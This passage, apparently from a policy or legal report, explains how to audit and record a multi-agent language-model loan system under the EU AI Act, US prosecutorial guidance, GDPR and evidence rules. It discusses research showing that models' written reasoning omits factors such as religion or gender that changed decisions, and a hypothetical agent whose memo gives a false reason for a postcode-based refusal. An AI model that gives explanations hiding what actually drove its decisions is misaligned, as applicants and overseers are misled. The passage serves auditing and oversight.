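| An interface to a fixed version that also returns token probabilities | The same, with results that others can repeat, and shifts too small to reverse a decision | Gradients, features and neurons |
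| The model itself | Whether altering its internals changes the decision | A complete account that a person can follow |

The interface must connect the auditor to the lender's own system. An auditor who rents the same language model directly may get different decisions, because the model would be running without the lender's instructions, tools or hand-overs.

Arcuschin and colleagues used paired tests, with access only to inputs and outputs, to find effects of religion and gender on loan decisions that the written reasoning did not mention. Their software groups the applications by similarity and shows a language model three from each of ten groups. That model proposes factors that might matter and ways to add or remove each one. The software then tests the factors on growing numbers of applications and abandons those that look unlikely to produce a clear result, which saves about a third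 of the queries. It also drops a factor if the tested model cites it in more than 30 per cent of the responses where the decision changed, because the aim is to find unmentioned influences.

To allow for chance differences between runs, the researchers use McNemar's test, which considers only the pairs where the two decisions differ. Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 pairs of files that are identical except for the postcode. In 60 pairs the system approves only the applicant from postcode X, and in 25 only the one from postcode Y. Random variation should affect both sides about equally, so the auditor tests how uneven the split is:

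(60 − 25)² / (60 + 25) = 14.4

If the postcode made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur roughly twice in 10,000 tests. The approval rates differ by 3.5 percentage points. An auditor who tests many factors has to demand stronger evidence for each, because some will look important by chance. With 20 factors, the researchers' correction would lower the usual 5 per cent threshold to 0.25 per cent, and this result, at roughly 0.02 per cent, would still be statistically significant.

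About a third of the effects that the software flagged had 95 per cent confidence intervals that included zero, so an auditor should repeat a test before accusing a lender. Factors that nobody proposes also go untested. Like a comparison of other applicants' files, such a test cannot show what decided this applicant's case. To find that out, the auditor has to alter the applicant's own file and run each version many times.

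### Using an interpretable model for the deciding step

The lender could avoid many of these difficulties if the agents only prepared the file and a simpler, inherently interpretable model made the recommendation. A person can follow the whole calculation of such a model, which might be a short list of rules or a scorecard that adds up points. Here is an invented scorecard with a pass mark of 50.

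| Factor | Points with the recorded income | Points with the correct income |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly income | 15 | 35 |
| Time in the job | 10 | 10 |
| Repayment record | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 45 | 65 |

A reader can add up the points and see that the wrong income caused the refusal and that eight months in the job would not have prevented approval, without rerunning a model or estimating a probability. Because the points are added, the effect of income is 20 points whatever order the factors come in. The scorecard doesn't include postcode, but an auditor would still need to check whether any of its factors acts as a proxy for it.

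Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, argues that the difference in accuracy between interpretable and opaque models is often insignificant when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised features. Credit data usually have such features. In a 2018 competition on home-equity loans, organised by the credit-scoring company FICO, Rudin's team entered a model made of additive parts that was about as accurate as the opaque models they tried.

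*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model that predicts which pneumonia patients will die by adding up separate effects for single factors and pairs of factors. It was at least as accurate as a random forest, a common opaque method. The model had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, because patients with asthma were treated more intensively and so survived more often. Doctors could see this dangerous rule and remove it, but they might not have noticed it in an opaque model.

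Freiesleben and colleagues' point about equally good models helps explain such results. If many different models fit the same data about equally well, one of them may be simple enough to read, though this is not guaranteed. These studies also predate today's language models and used tables of established features rather than letters and bank statements. The lender can measure how much accuracy, if any, it would lose with a simple model by testing both simple and complex models on past loans with known outcomes. It will not have outcomes for the people it refused, which limits what the comparison can show about either model.

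Making the decision step interpretable does not make the rest of the system interpretable. If the scorecard gave points for the income analyst's rating, a reader could see that "steady but modest" had lowered the applicant's score by ten points, but not why the analyst had chosen those words. The lender would do better to score recorded facts, such as income and months in the job. This applicant's score would still have been too low for a loan, because the document reader would have supplied an income of 2,400 euros, but the loan officer would have had a single figure to check against the payslip.

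## What compliance teams must keep and be able to show

A compliance team must keep the records the law requires and produce them when an authority or court demands them, but it does not have to find out why the risk analyst recommended refusal. For the software firm and the lender, most of these duties come from six articles of the AI Act. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties but left most of their content unchanged. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary of the eight main changes, lists simpler paperwork for some companies but no changes to the rules on logs, instructions or human oversight.

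### Technical documentation

Article 11 requires the software firm to write technical documentation before it sells the system, and to keep it up to date. The documentation must show authorities how the system meets the Act's requirements. Annex IV lists the contents, which include the system's general logic, how its components feed into one another, the test results and the measures for human oversight. For the loan system, a diagram of the components would show that both analysts take the income from the document reader and have no access to the payslip, so a reader could predict that a single misreading would affect both.

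The firm must keep the documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. Small and medium-sized firms may use a simplified form. According to Orrick, the amendment also allows this for firms with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to 150 million euros or a balance sheet of up to 129 million.

No outside body has to check a credit system's documentation before the system is sold. Of the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve independent assessors, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. The software firm assesses its own credit system, so a gap may go unnoticed until a national authority asks for the documentation.

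### What Article 12 requires of a log

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The recorded events must help to identify situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or may undergo a substantial modification. They must also help the provider to monitor the system after the sale and the deployer to monitor it in use.

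Article 12 specifies log contents only for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example from camera images. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The article has no such list for a credit system, so the software firm has to work out from the three purposes whether to record prompts, tool results, model versions, hand-overs or approvals. The article does not mention tamper evidence either.

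The lender's log might therefore satisfy Article 12 even though it omits the loan officer's signature. An approval does not clearly fall under any of the three purposes, although an authority could argue that a deployer cannot monitor a system without knowing which recommendations its staff accepted. The misread income fits the first purpose better, because a wrongful refusal can affect a person's rights. The log would show the misreading only as a mismatch between the figure the text-extraction tool returned and the one the agent wrote, and only if the provider chose to record both.

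A single list of fields would be hard to write for uses as different as lending, exam marking and border control, which is a reason to leave the choice open. The disadvantage falls on the deployer, which may discover after a complaint that the provider chose fields for the provider's own purposes. A lender that wants to prove it followed its approval rule has to ask for an approval field before it buys the system.

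### Instructions and human oversight

Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that state, among other things, how accurate the system is and which known circumstances may create risks. The instructions must also describe, where applicable, what the system can do to help explain its output and, where relevant, how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs.

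For the loan system, an accuracy figure for each component would help the officer more than one for the final recommendation. If the instructions state that the document reader misreads the income on 1 in 200 payslips, and that the reviewer compares the agents' reports with one another but not with the source document, the officer would know to open the payslip. If they state only that the recommendations agree with those of experienced staff in 95 per cent of cases, the officer would have no reason to suspect the income in particular.

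Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override or disregard that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires the lender to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

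A signature is weak evidence of such oversight. The compliance team could add the officer's training record, a written policy that lets officers overrule the system, and a log of whether the officer opened the payslip before signing. It could also count how often officers disagree with the system. If they approved 2,000 recommendations in a row without changing any, either the system was unusually accurate or the officers weren't really checking. To find out which, the lender could plant a few test files with a wrong income and see how many the officers catch.

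The Act is stricter about biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. It does not require a second person to review a refused loan, or a record of how the first person reached a view.

### Six months of logs

Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26 requires deployers, to keep the logs that their high-risk systems generate, "to the extent such logs are under their control". They must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance must keep the logs as part of the records that financial-services law already requires, so a longer period may apply to them.

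Six months is a short time to keep logs of a loan decision. Suppose the lender refuses the applicant in January, and the applicant first learns in September that the file contained the wrong income. If the lender and the software firm both deleted their logs after six months, the technical documentation would still describe for years how the document reader works, but no log would show what it read on the applicant's payslip. The lender could hardly argue that six months suited the system's purpose if applicants can bring claims for several years.

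Authorities can demand both kinds of record. The amendment also clarifies that bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, request the Act's documentation through the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. That authority must respond without undue delay. Rights bodies can still use any existing powers to approach a company directly. A lender may therefore receive two requests about the same refusal under different laws, and needs one record it can use to answer both.

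### When the duties apply

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the recitals, they were postponed because the technical standards were late and several countries had yet to set up the authorities that enforce the Act. Parliament adopted the amendment on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). It became Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect on the third day after its publication. Orrick reported on 29 July, a few days before the old deadline, that the regulation was in force.

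The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as the lender's, and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products that EU safety law covers.

A firm that lawfully sold the first unit of a high-risk AI system before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

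This exemption is hard to apply to systems built on language models, because the model company might replace the model behind the document reader while the software firm leaves its own code alone. The recitals refer only to a "significant change" in the design and leave open whether a new model counts as one. A lender relying on the exemption would need version records to prove that nothing significant had changed, but those are among the records the exemption would otherwise spare it from keeping.

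### Logging standards

A company can meet the Act's requirements in its own way, but following a harmonised standard is easier. The European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request. The JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* explains that once the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to a standard, a system that follows it has a legal presumption of conformity. An authority would then have to show that the system falls short.

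No harmonised standard for logging exists yet. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for comment on 28 May 2026. Its catalogue entry, *prEN 18229-1* (2026), lists publication for 30 May 2027, about six months before the duties start. If publication slipped by half a year, the software firm would not have the standard when its duties began.

The draft covers how to choose which events to log, regularly review that choice, store, retain and protect the logs, and handle privacy. It groups events by the purposes in Article 12. Only the part on remote biometric identification has a separate clause on the people who review results. A loan officer's approval might count as an event that helps a deployer monitor the system, but a lender should not assume so.

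The international counterpart is ISO/IEC 24970. The vote on an earlier draft, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (ISO/IEC, 2025), closed on 10 February 2026, and the standard had reached its final draft by June. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes the international standard as the technical foundation, which the European standard refers to and maps onto the AI Act. Neither standard was final on 5 June 2026.

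The international standard is for use with a risk management system, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. What gets logged therefore depends on which risks the provider foresees. If the software firm had listed misread documents among its risks, it would have a reason to record the tool's output next to the agent's, but if it had thought only of biased recommendations, it might record little besides the memo.

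Companies can already use one related standard, EN 18286:2026, on quality management for AI. The Commission announced its Official Journal reference in October 2026, and Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) describes it as the first harmonised standard for high-risk systems. It concerns how a provider runs its organisation, so it does not specify which fields belong in a log. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how the bodies that draft AI standards work.

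### What American prosecutors and bank examiners will look for

In the United States, companies are under pressure to keep records because not having them can have consequences. On 3 December 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche sent federal prosecutors a memorandum on companies that develop or use AI. He told them to ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of the instructions, decisions, warnings and actions of the people involved, and of what the system did. The sample questions include whether independent staff can reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems and outside companies, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins (Robinson, 2026, *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*).

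The memorandum names zero data retention as a choice that prosecutors should examine. Under this arrangement, the company that runs a model does not store prompts and outputs after processing them, with exceptions that vary between companies. Prosecutors should ask whether the choice was reasonable given the risks, and whether the company that made it kept other evidence. If the lender had American business and rented its model on these terms, it could show prosecutors its own complete trace, provided it had kept one. Otherwise, it would have to explain why nobody could reconstruct a refusal.

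The DOJ guidance "creates no new legal obligations" (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*) and prescribes no record-keeping procedure. A company does not break the law by failing to keep the records the guidance describes. But prosecutors weigh a company's compliance programme when they decide whether to bring charges. They may give credit for a sound programme even if it failed to prevent misconduct, and a company with no records will struggle to show that it had one. Telling an AI system to "follow the law" does not by itself show that a company's controls work.

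The memorandum also does not change the elements of any offence. Unexpected behaviour by an AI system does not on its own make the company criminally liable, and under most statutes weak controls do not prove intent. A criminal case over the lender's misread payslip would therefore be unlikely. A case over a long run of refusals that managers knew were wrong would be more likely, and the log of warnings would then matter more than the log of any single loan.

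The Department of Justice (2026) said the guidance was meant to make its assessments predictable. In the same announcement, Stephen Weiss, who co-chairs the department's AI task force, urged companies to "scope agent authority, monitor impact in real time, and welcome independent testing". The task force may still revise the guidance.

In November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework for bank examiners on generative and agentic AI, including its use in credit decisions. The OCC (2026) lists documentation and auditability among 16 components, along with testing, internal audit and the risks of relying on suppliers. It suggests that controls should increase with the possible consequences of a failure rather than with the sophistication of the technology. For example, a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier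 than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. By that measure, the lender's document reader deserves close attention even though it only copies figures.

The Justice Department's memorandum also refers to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026. According to Smalley, the memorandum calls for internal controls rigorous enough to ensure that AI works as planned and that companies find and fix problems quickly. An outside audit confirming that the model company had such controls might reassure the lender about its supplier, but it would not produce the trace of a particular loan.

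### When a supplier holds the evidence

The lender has to answer for the refusal, but other companies hold much of the evidence. Jankov and Piernot (2026), in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, point out that this is common because an AI-assisted decision passes through models, data sources and software that different organisations control. Companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents or the thresholds that shaped the result.

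In the loan case, the evidence might lie with three companies.

| Company | What it holds | What it could show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lender | The payslip, the memo, the officer's signature and the letter | That the memo gives the wrong income |
| Software firm | The agents' instructions, tool results and hand-overs | Where 4,200 became 2,400 |
| Model company | The exact model version, and any reasoning that it hides from customers | Whether a replay uses the same model |

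The AI Act requires the software firm, as the provider, and the lender, as the deployer, to keep their own logs. The model company is neither for this system, so Articles 19 and 26 do not apply to the logs on its servers. It must give firms that build on its model certain documentation, but this describes the model in general, not how it processed a particular payslip.

Article 25 fills part of the gap by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. This duty protects the software firm. The lender is not a party to the agreement, so it has to negotiate its own rights with the firm.

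| Contract term | Use in the loan case |
| --- | --- |
| Export of the full trace of each run | The lender can find the misreading itself |
| Notice of every change to a model or prompt | The lender knows whether the faulty reader is still running |
| A stop on deletion once someone complains | The evidence survives beyond six months |
| Access to the old version for a fixed period | An engineer can replay the case with the correct income |
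| Matching terms between the software firm and the model company | The software firm can deliver what it promised |

The last term is the hardest to get. A consumer lender has some influence over the software firm, but both may be unable to change a large model company's standard terms. If that company refuses, the software firm can switch to an open model and keep the model versions itself, though quality may be lower.

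Contracts can also fail when a supplier goes bankrupt or loses data, so the lender should keep its own copy. One way is to route every request to a model through a gateway, software that copies the request and the response before passing them on. The gateway has to sit inside the software firm's system, between the agents and their model, and send its copies to storage that the lender controls. If it sits between the lender and the software firm, it records only the payslip going in and the memo coming out, and misses the hand-over in between.

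Such a gateway makes zero data retention easier to defend, because the model company holds no personal data and the lender still has the evidence. The gateway cannot capture what the model company never sends, such as hidden reasoning. The lender also has to trust the company's statement about which model version produced the answer.

### When data-protection law limits the record

A complete trace of the loan run contains the applicant's name, employer, salary and address several times. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, the lender may collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and may keep them in identifiable form only for as long as it needs them. A possible future use does not count as such a purpose. Some of the data are especially sensitive, such as the church tax deductions on a German payslip, which can reveal the employee's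 religion.

In *Privacy by Architecture Makes AI Compliance Work*, Hahn and Alva (2026) argue that ordinary privacy principles apply to AI but are harder to put into practice, partly because an agent may decide which data to fetch. The easiest remedy is to give each agent less data. If the document reader passes on only the income and the start date, the church tax never appears in later entries, so nobody has to remove it.

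The two laws do not flatly contradict each other. The duty to keep logs for six months gives the lender a legal ground to hold the personal data in them for that time. After that, it needs another ground. Defending against possible legal claims is a recognised ground, but it does not justify keeping every token of every run indefinitely. The lender can set different retention periods for different parts of the record.

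| Part of the record | Purpose | When to delete it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded income, versions, times and approval | Answering a claim | When the time limit for claims has passed |
| Hash of the payslip file | Matching it with the applicant's copy | At the same time |
| Payslip and extracted text | Finding the misreading | After the period for complaints, or when a dispute ends |
| Full messages between agents | Repairs and monitoring | After six months, unless someone has complained |

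Suppose the applicant complains after the lender has deleted the payslip. The lender's record gives the income as 2,400 euros, but the applicant still has the original file, which gives 4,200. The lender hashes that file and compares it with the stored hash. If they match, the applicant uploaded this exact file and the system misread it. The method fails if the applicant has only a new scan, because any difference in the file changes the hash. Even with a match, the lender cannot tell whether the tool or the agent made the mistake, because the extracted text is gone.

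The lender must be able to delete personal data without breaking the hash chain that protects the log. It can store the data separately and put only a hash of each item in the chain, which still verifies after the data are deleted. But a hash of a single income figure is easy to reverse, because anyone with a computer can hash every whole number from 0 to 10,000 in a fraction of a second and look for the match. The lender should therefore add a long random value to each item before hashing it, and delete that value along with the data.

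Privacy law can also hinder testing for discrimination, because a lender may need data about applicants' religion to find out whether religion affects its decisions. The amendment to the AI Act extends an existing exception to deployers of high-risk systems, allowing them to process such sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. According to Orrick, they must first consider synthetic or less sensitive data, and must then restrict access and delete the data in good time. The amendment does not require anyone to test for bias. Paired tests on invented applications often avoid the privacy problem because they involve no real applicant's religion.

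American prosecutors and European privacy regulators could judge the same deletion differently. A lender operating in both the United States and Europe might delete the agents' messages after six months to comply with the GDPR, then face a prosecutor who asks why they are missing. Robinson lists the treatment of such choices as an open question about the memorandum. The lender's best answer to both the prosecutor and the regulators would be a retention schedule, written before the dispute, that gives reasons for each period.

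### What full compliance would give the applicant

Suppose the software firm and the lender comply with all six articles. An authority could establish which version of the document reader ran and what the lender did to supervise the system. If the provider chose to log the value, the authority could also establish that the reader recorded 2,400 euros. The applicant could get the income corrected.

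None of the six articles requires anyone to rerun the file with an income of 4,200 euros. Article 13 comes closest to addressing why the system recommended refusal, because it requires the instructions to describe any features that help explain the output. The software firm could cite the risk analyst's memo as such a feature. However, the article sets no test of whether the memo reflects what drove the recommendation, and the experiments on written reasoning give reason to doubt that it does. The Act also gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation, but the lender would have to base its explanation on these same records unless it ran further tests.

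Analyst B refuses everyone from the applicant's postcode. If the lender used it instead of analyst A, the lender could hold the same documentation, logs and signature for this refusal and meet the same record-keeping duties.

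## What courts can ask of an AI system's output

A dispute over the refused loan could reach a court in two ways. The lender might offer the risk memo as evidence, perhaps to prove that the applicant could not afford the repayments. Or the applicant might challenge the refusal and demand to know how the lender reached it. American law has detailed rules on what evidence is acceptable, whereas judges in much of continental Europe weigh evidence freely. EU law is more useful to someone who wants a decision explained. To apply both bodies of law, suppose the lender does business in the United States and Europe.

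### Four requirements for expert opinions

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony in American federal courts. Before the jury hears an expert, the judge decides whether the party calling the expert has shown that the testimony more likely than not meets four requirements. A credit analyst who testified that the applicant was a poor risk would have to meet all four. The discussion below applies the same requirements to the risk memo, as if it were the analyst's testimony.

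| Requirement | What would support the memo | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It helps the judge or jury | It weighs several documents that a layperson might misjudge | The 29 per cent is simple arithmetic |
| It rests on sufficient facts or data | The log contains everything the risk analyst received | The risk analyst never received the payslip, and its income figure was wrong |
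| It comes from reliable principles and methods | Outsiders tested the whole system on files like this one | The software firm tested only the underlying language model |
| It applies those methods reliably to this case | The trace shows that each agent did its job | The trace shows the misreading, and that the reviewer let it pass |

Showing that a method is reliable takes different evidence from showing that it worked correctly in one case. Suppose an independent study finds that the document reader misreads the income on only 1 payslip in 200. That supports the method, but it cannot show whether the reader misread this applicant's payslip. Anyone can see that it did by comparing the payslip with the trace.

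A study of the document reader alone would not be enough either, because the lender needs results from complete runs. If five steps each go right 99 per cent of the time and fail independently, all five go right in about 95 per cent of runs. The real figure could be higher if the reviewer catches mistakes, or lower if one agent's error makes the next agent's more likely.

These requirements matter only if the lender offers the memo to prove that its assessment is correct. If the lender only wants to show what the loan officer read before signing, the memo is an ordinary document, and the main question is whether it is genuine.

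Who presents the memo also matters. If a credit expert relies on it in court, Rule 702 applies, and the applicant's lawyer can ask why the expert never opened the payslip. If the loan officer simply produces the memo, the rule does not clearly apply. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, describes such a witness as someone who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. Furman, a federal judge, chairs the committee that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules.

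### Why a genuine record may still be unreliable

A party that offers a document must also show that it is what the party claims. The standard is low, because the judge only has to find that a reasonable jury could accept the document as genuine. A signed, hash-chained log with an outside witness should meet it easily. Meeting it doesn't show that the log's contents are accurate, since the log would be equally genuine whether it recorded an income of 2,400 euros or 4,200.

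Courts sometimes mix the questions of authenticity and reliability. Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate evidence by showing that the process behind it "produces an accurate result", which is a matter of reliability. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*'s online edition, examined federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 and found only 19 that discussed authentication under this rule. The party offering the evidence had relied on the rule in two of them.

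Some of those courts required more than proof of origin. One held that a certificate for spreadsheets of encrypted messages did not establish where the information came from or whether it was reliable. Another refused to treat data on a delivery truck's movements as self-authenticating because the certificates did not address the system's accuracy. A lender whose engineer certified only that the log was an exact copy could face the same objection.

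The lender might also challenge the applicant's payslip by alleging that somebody had made it with AI. Under a working draft from Furman's committee, the lender would first have to present enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. The applicant would then have to show that the payslip was more likely than not authentic. Only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had so far dealt with a challenge to evidence as a deepfake, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026).

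### The course of proposed Rule 707

Proposed Rule 707 is meant to stop parties from avoiding Rule 702 by presenting a machine's opinion without an expert. The committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish a first version, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to the law firm Proskauer. The two-sentence version published on 15 August 2025 applied the four requirements of Rule 702 to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert and exempted simple scientific instruments. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) received more than 70 written comments on it and heard testimony at two hearings.

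Supporters argued that the gap already does harm. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. In its account of the endorsement, the American College of Trial Lawyers pointed out that such output often works like expert testimony. A jury that hears an AI system's output rating a borrower as a poor risk may give it as much weight as a human expert's opinion.

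The Justice Department replied that Rule 702 already covers AI evidence and that the proposal addressed speculative future needs. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, worried that the proposal would threaten evidence that courts have long accepted, such as location data and surveillance footage. Other critics warned that poorer litigants cannot afford experts on complex AI systems. The applicant would face that difficulty, although under the proposal the lender would have to prove that its own memo is reliable.

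The Washington Legal Foundation shared the aim of the proposed rule but opposed its text, arguing in *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) that the rule would let in more unreliable testimony. This could happen if parties read the rule as permission to replace a live expert with machine output. The committee evidently saw the danger, since it says in the notes to its revised draft that it does not intend to encourage parties to do this.

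The May 2026 revision met several of the objections. It covers "artificial intelligence" instead of everything machine-generated, requires reasonable notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The new definition of AI is still broad because it includes any machine-based system that makes predictions or recommendations for objectives set by people, which could include a simple computerised scorecard.

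The draft notes also say that a judge would usually ask about records: what the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. The judge would also ask whether independent evaluators and the opposing party had access to the system, and whether tests resembled the case at hand. A lender with a full trace, pinned versions and a written retention schedule could answer the questions about records, but it would need the software firm's cooperation to answer those about access.

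The notes advise courts that if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, they should usually find that its reliability has not been established. They attribute this lack of explanation to a machine that "has developed the ability to program itself". That describes language models poorly. They are hard to explain because training sets billions of numbers that nobody chose individually. Applied strictly, the advice would exclude almost everything such models produce.

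However, under the notes, a party can overcome the problem through an expert who describes the training and validation studies that show a low error rate. For language models, this exception would probably decide most cases. It would guard reasonably well against misread payslips but poorly against hidden discrimination. Analyst B, which refuses everyone from one postcode, could score well in a validation study if people there happened to default more often.

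A memo that passes these tests would still raise a problem at trial, because nobody can cross-examine it. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that represents companies and defence lawyers, asks in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* whether evidence admitted without an expert can be "meaningfully tested". The draft notes suggest that an opponent could point to inconsistencies in the machine's output, much as a lawyer confronts a witness with an earlier statement. Replays would reveal these inconsistencies. If 20 runs of the same file gave 12 refusals and 8 approvals, a jury would have good reason to doubt the memo. But the applicant would need access to the system to use this method.

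After revising the text, the committee decided not to republish it until technical experts had examined it in the autumn. Proskauer writes that the Standing Committee, which reviews the proposals, sent the rule back in June 2026, but the U.S. Courts (2026) report on that meeting records no such vote and lists the rule only under "continued consideration". PRIA's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026) announced that the evidence committee would next meet on 15 October in Boston. The committee also planned a symposium that month on whether the rule was needed. On 16 October, IBTimes UK described judges as still considering the changes. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. If the rule survives, it can take effect in December 2029 at the earliest, according to the *Texas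 Law Review* essay.

### Bellin's alternative through hearsay law

Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) summarises an article in which the law professor Jeffrey Bellin proposes extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. The long-standing rule against hearsay generally prevents witnesses in American courts from testifying about what another person told them, because that person is not there to answer questions. The rule does not clearly cover machines, so nothing directly stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit.

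Under the proposal, the loan officer could not simply tell a jury that the system had rated the applicant a poor risk. But the proposal would not exclude all AI statements, because hearsay law has many exceptions for statements that courts have reason to trust. Bellin argues that this framework is well suited to sorting good AI evidence from bad.

Furman's committee took the opposite view, considering the hearsay rule a bad fit because its remedy is cross-examination, which is impossible with an AI system. That objection is weaker than it looks, since hearsay law also regularly deals with statements by people who cannot appear. The exceptions to the rule could cause more trouble. The lender would probably invoke the one for records that a company makes routinely, and the applicant would then have to show that the memo was untrustworthy. Under Rule 707, the lender would instead have to prove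 that the memo was reliable. That difference could decide the case for an applicant without access to the system.

### What the Dun & Bradstreet judgment requires

An applicant who challenges the refusal in Europe can start with Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. If the company made an automated decision, they can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled on what this phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) on 27 February 2025.

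A mobile phone company refused a customer in Austria a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that the customer had too little financial standing. The Austrian data-protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment, and a court confirmed that the agency had not explained it sufficiently. The customer tried to have that ruling enforced, but the city of Vienna refused because it considered the information already provided to be enough. The dispute went to another Austrian court, which asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to disclose.

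The Court held that a person can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using their data to reach a particular result, such as a credit profile. The explanation must be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula or algorithm nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. The right exists so that people can check their data and contest the decision, which few could do from mathematics alone.

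In the case of the refused loan, the lender therefore could not meet its duty by sending the applicant the full trace, let alone the risk analyst's model weights. The applicant needs to know which data the system used and how it used them. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. To do that honestly, the lender has to rerun the file with altered data, because the record of the original run does not show this.

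The word "actually" also creates a problem for a lender that sends the risk memo as its explanation. It is concise and intelligible, but if analyst B wrote it, the memo gives low income as the reason for the refusal when the principle actually applied was to refuse people from one postcode. The judgment requires an accurate account but does not prescribe a test of accuracy. A court could test the memo by asking the lender what happened to the decision when it changed the applicant's income.

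The Court ruled that a company cannot automatically refuse an explanation on the grounds that it would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, as companies often argue. The company must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot impose a general rule denying access whenever a trade secret is at stake. In the loan case, a judge might examine the agents' instructions in confidence and give the applicant only the parts that explain the refusal. However, the lender can submit only what it holds, so it depends on its contracts with the software firm and the model company for the rest.

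The GDPR's rule on automated decisions covers only those based "solely" on automated processing, so the lender could argue that the rule does not apply because a loan officer signed the refusal. The Court limited this argument in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, where it held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. Regulators also disregard a human step that is a mere formality. If officers almost never overruled the system, the applicant could use the lender's own log to argue that the system had made the decision. The applicant has a right to a copy of the data, including the recorded income, whether or not that argument succeeds.

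### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation even when a human makes the final decision. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. For example, a loan applicant would ask the lender for an explanation, not the software firm, and could do so even if a loan officer had signed the decision.

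The right excludes systems for critical infrastructure, is subject to exceptions in other EU or national law, and applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. It also concerns the system's role in the decision, which is easier to describe than the reasons for the system's output. The lender might write that its software had recommended refusal because of a low income and a short time in the job, and that an officer had reviewed the recommendation and agreed. This arguably describes the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it would be the same for analysts A and B.

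It is also uncertain whether the applicant can use Article 86 yet. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, along with most of the Act. The delay the Commission proposed in November 2025 concerned Chapter III, which contains the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the duties that follow. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so its date did not change unless the adopted amendment went further than the proposal. But a lender could argue that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply in December 2027, and that the right therefore does not apply before then. An applicant could answer that Annex III already lists credit assessment. The text supports both readings, so a court needs to decide.

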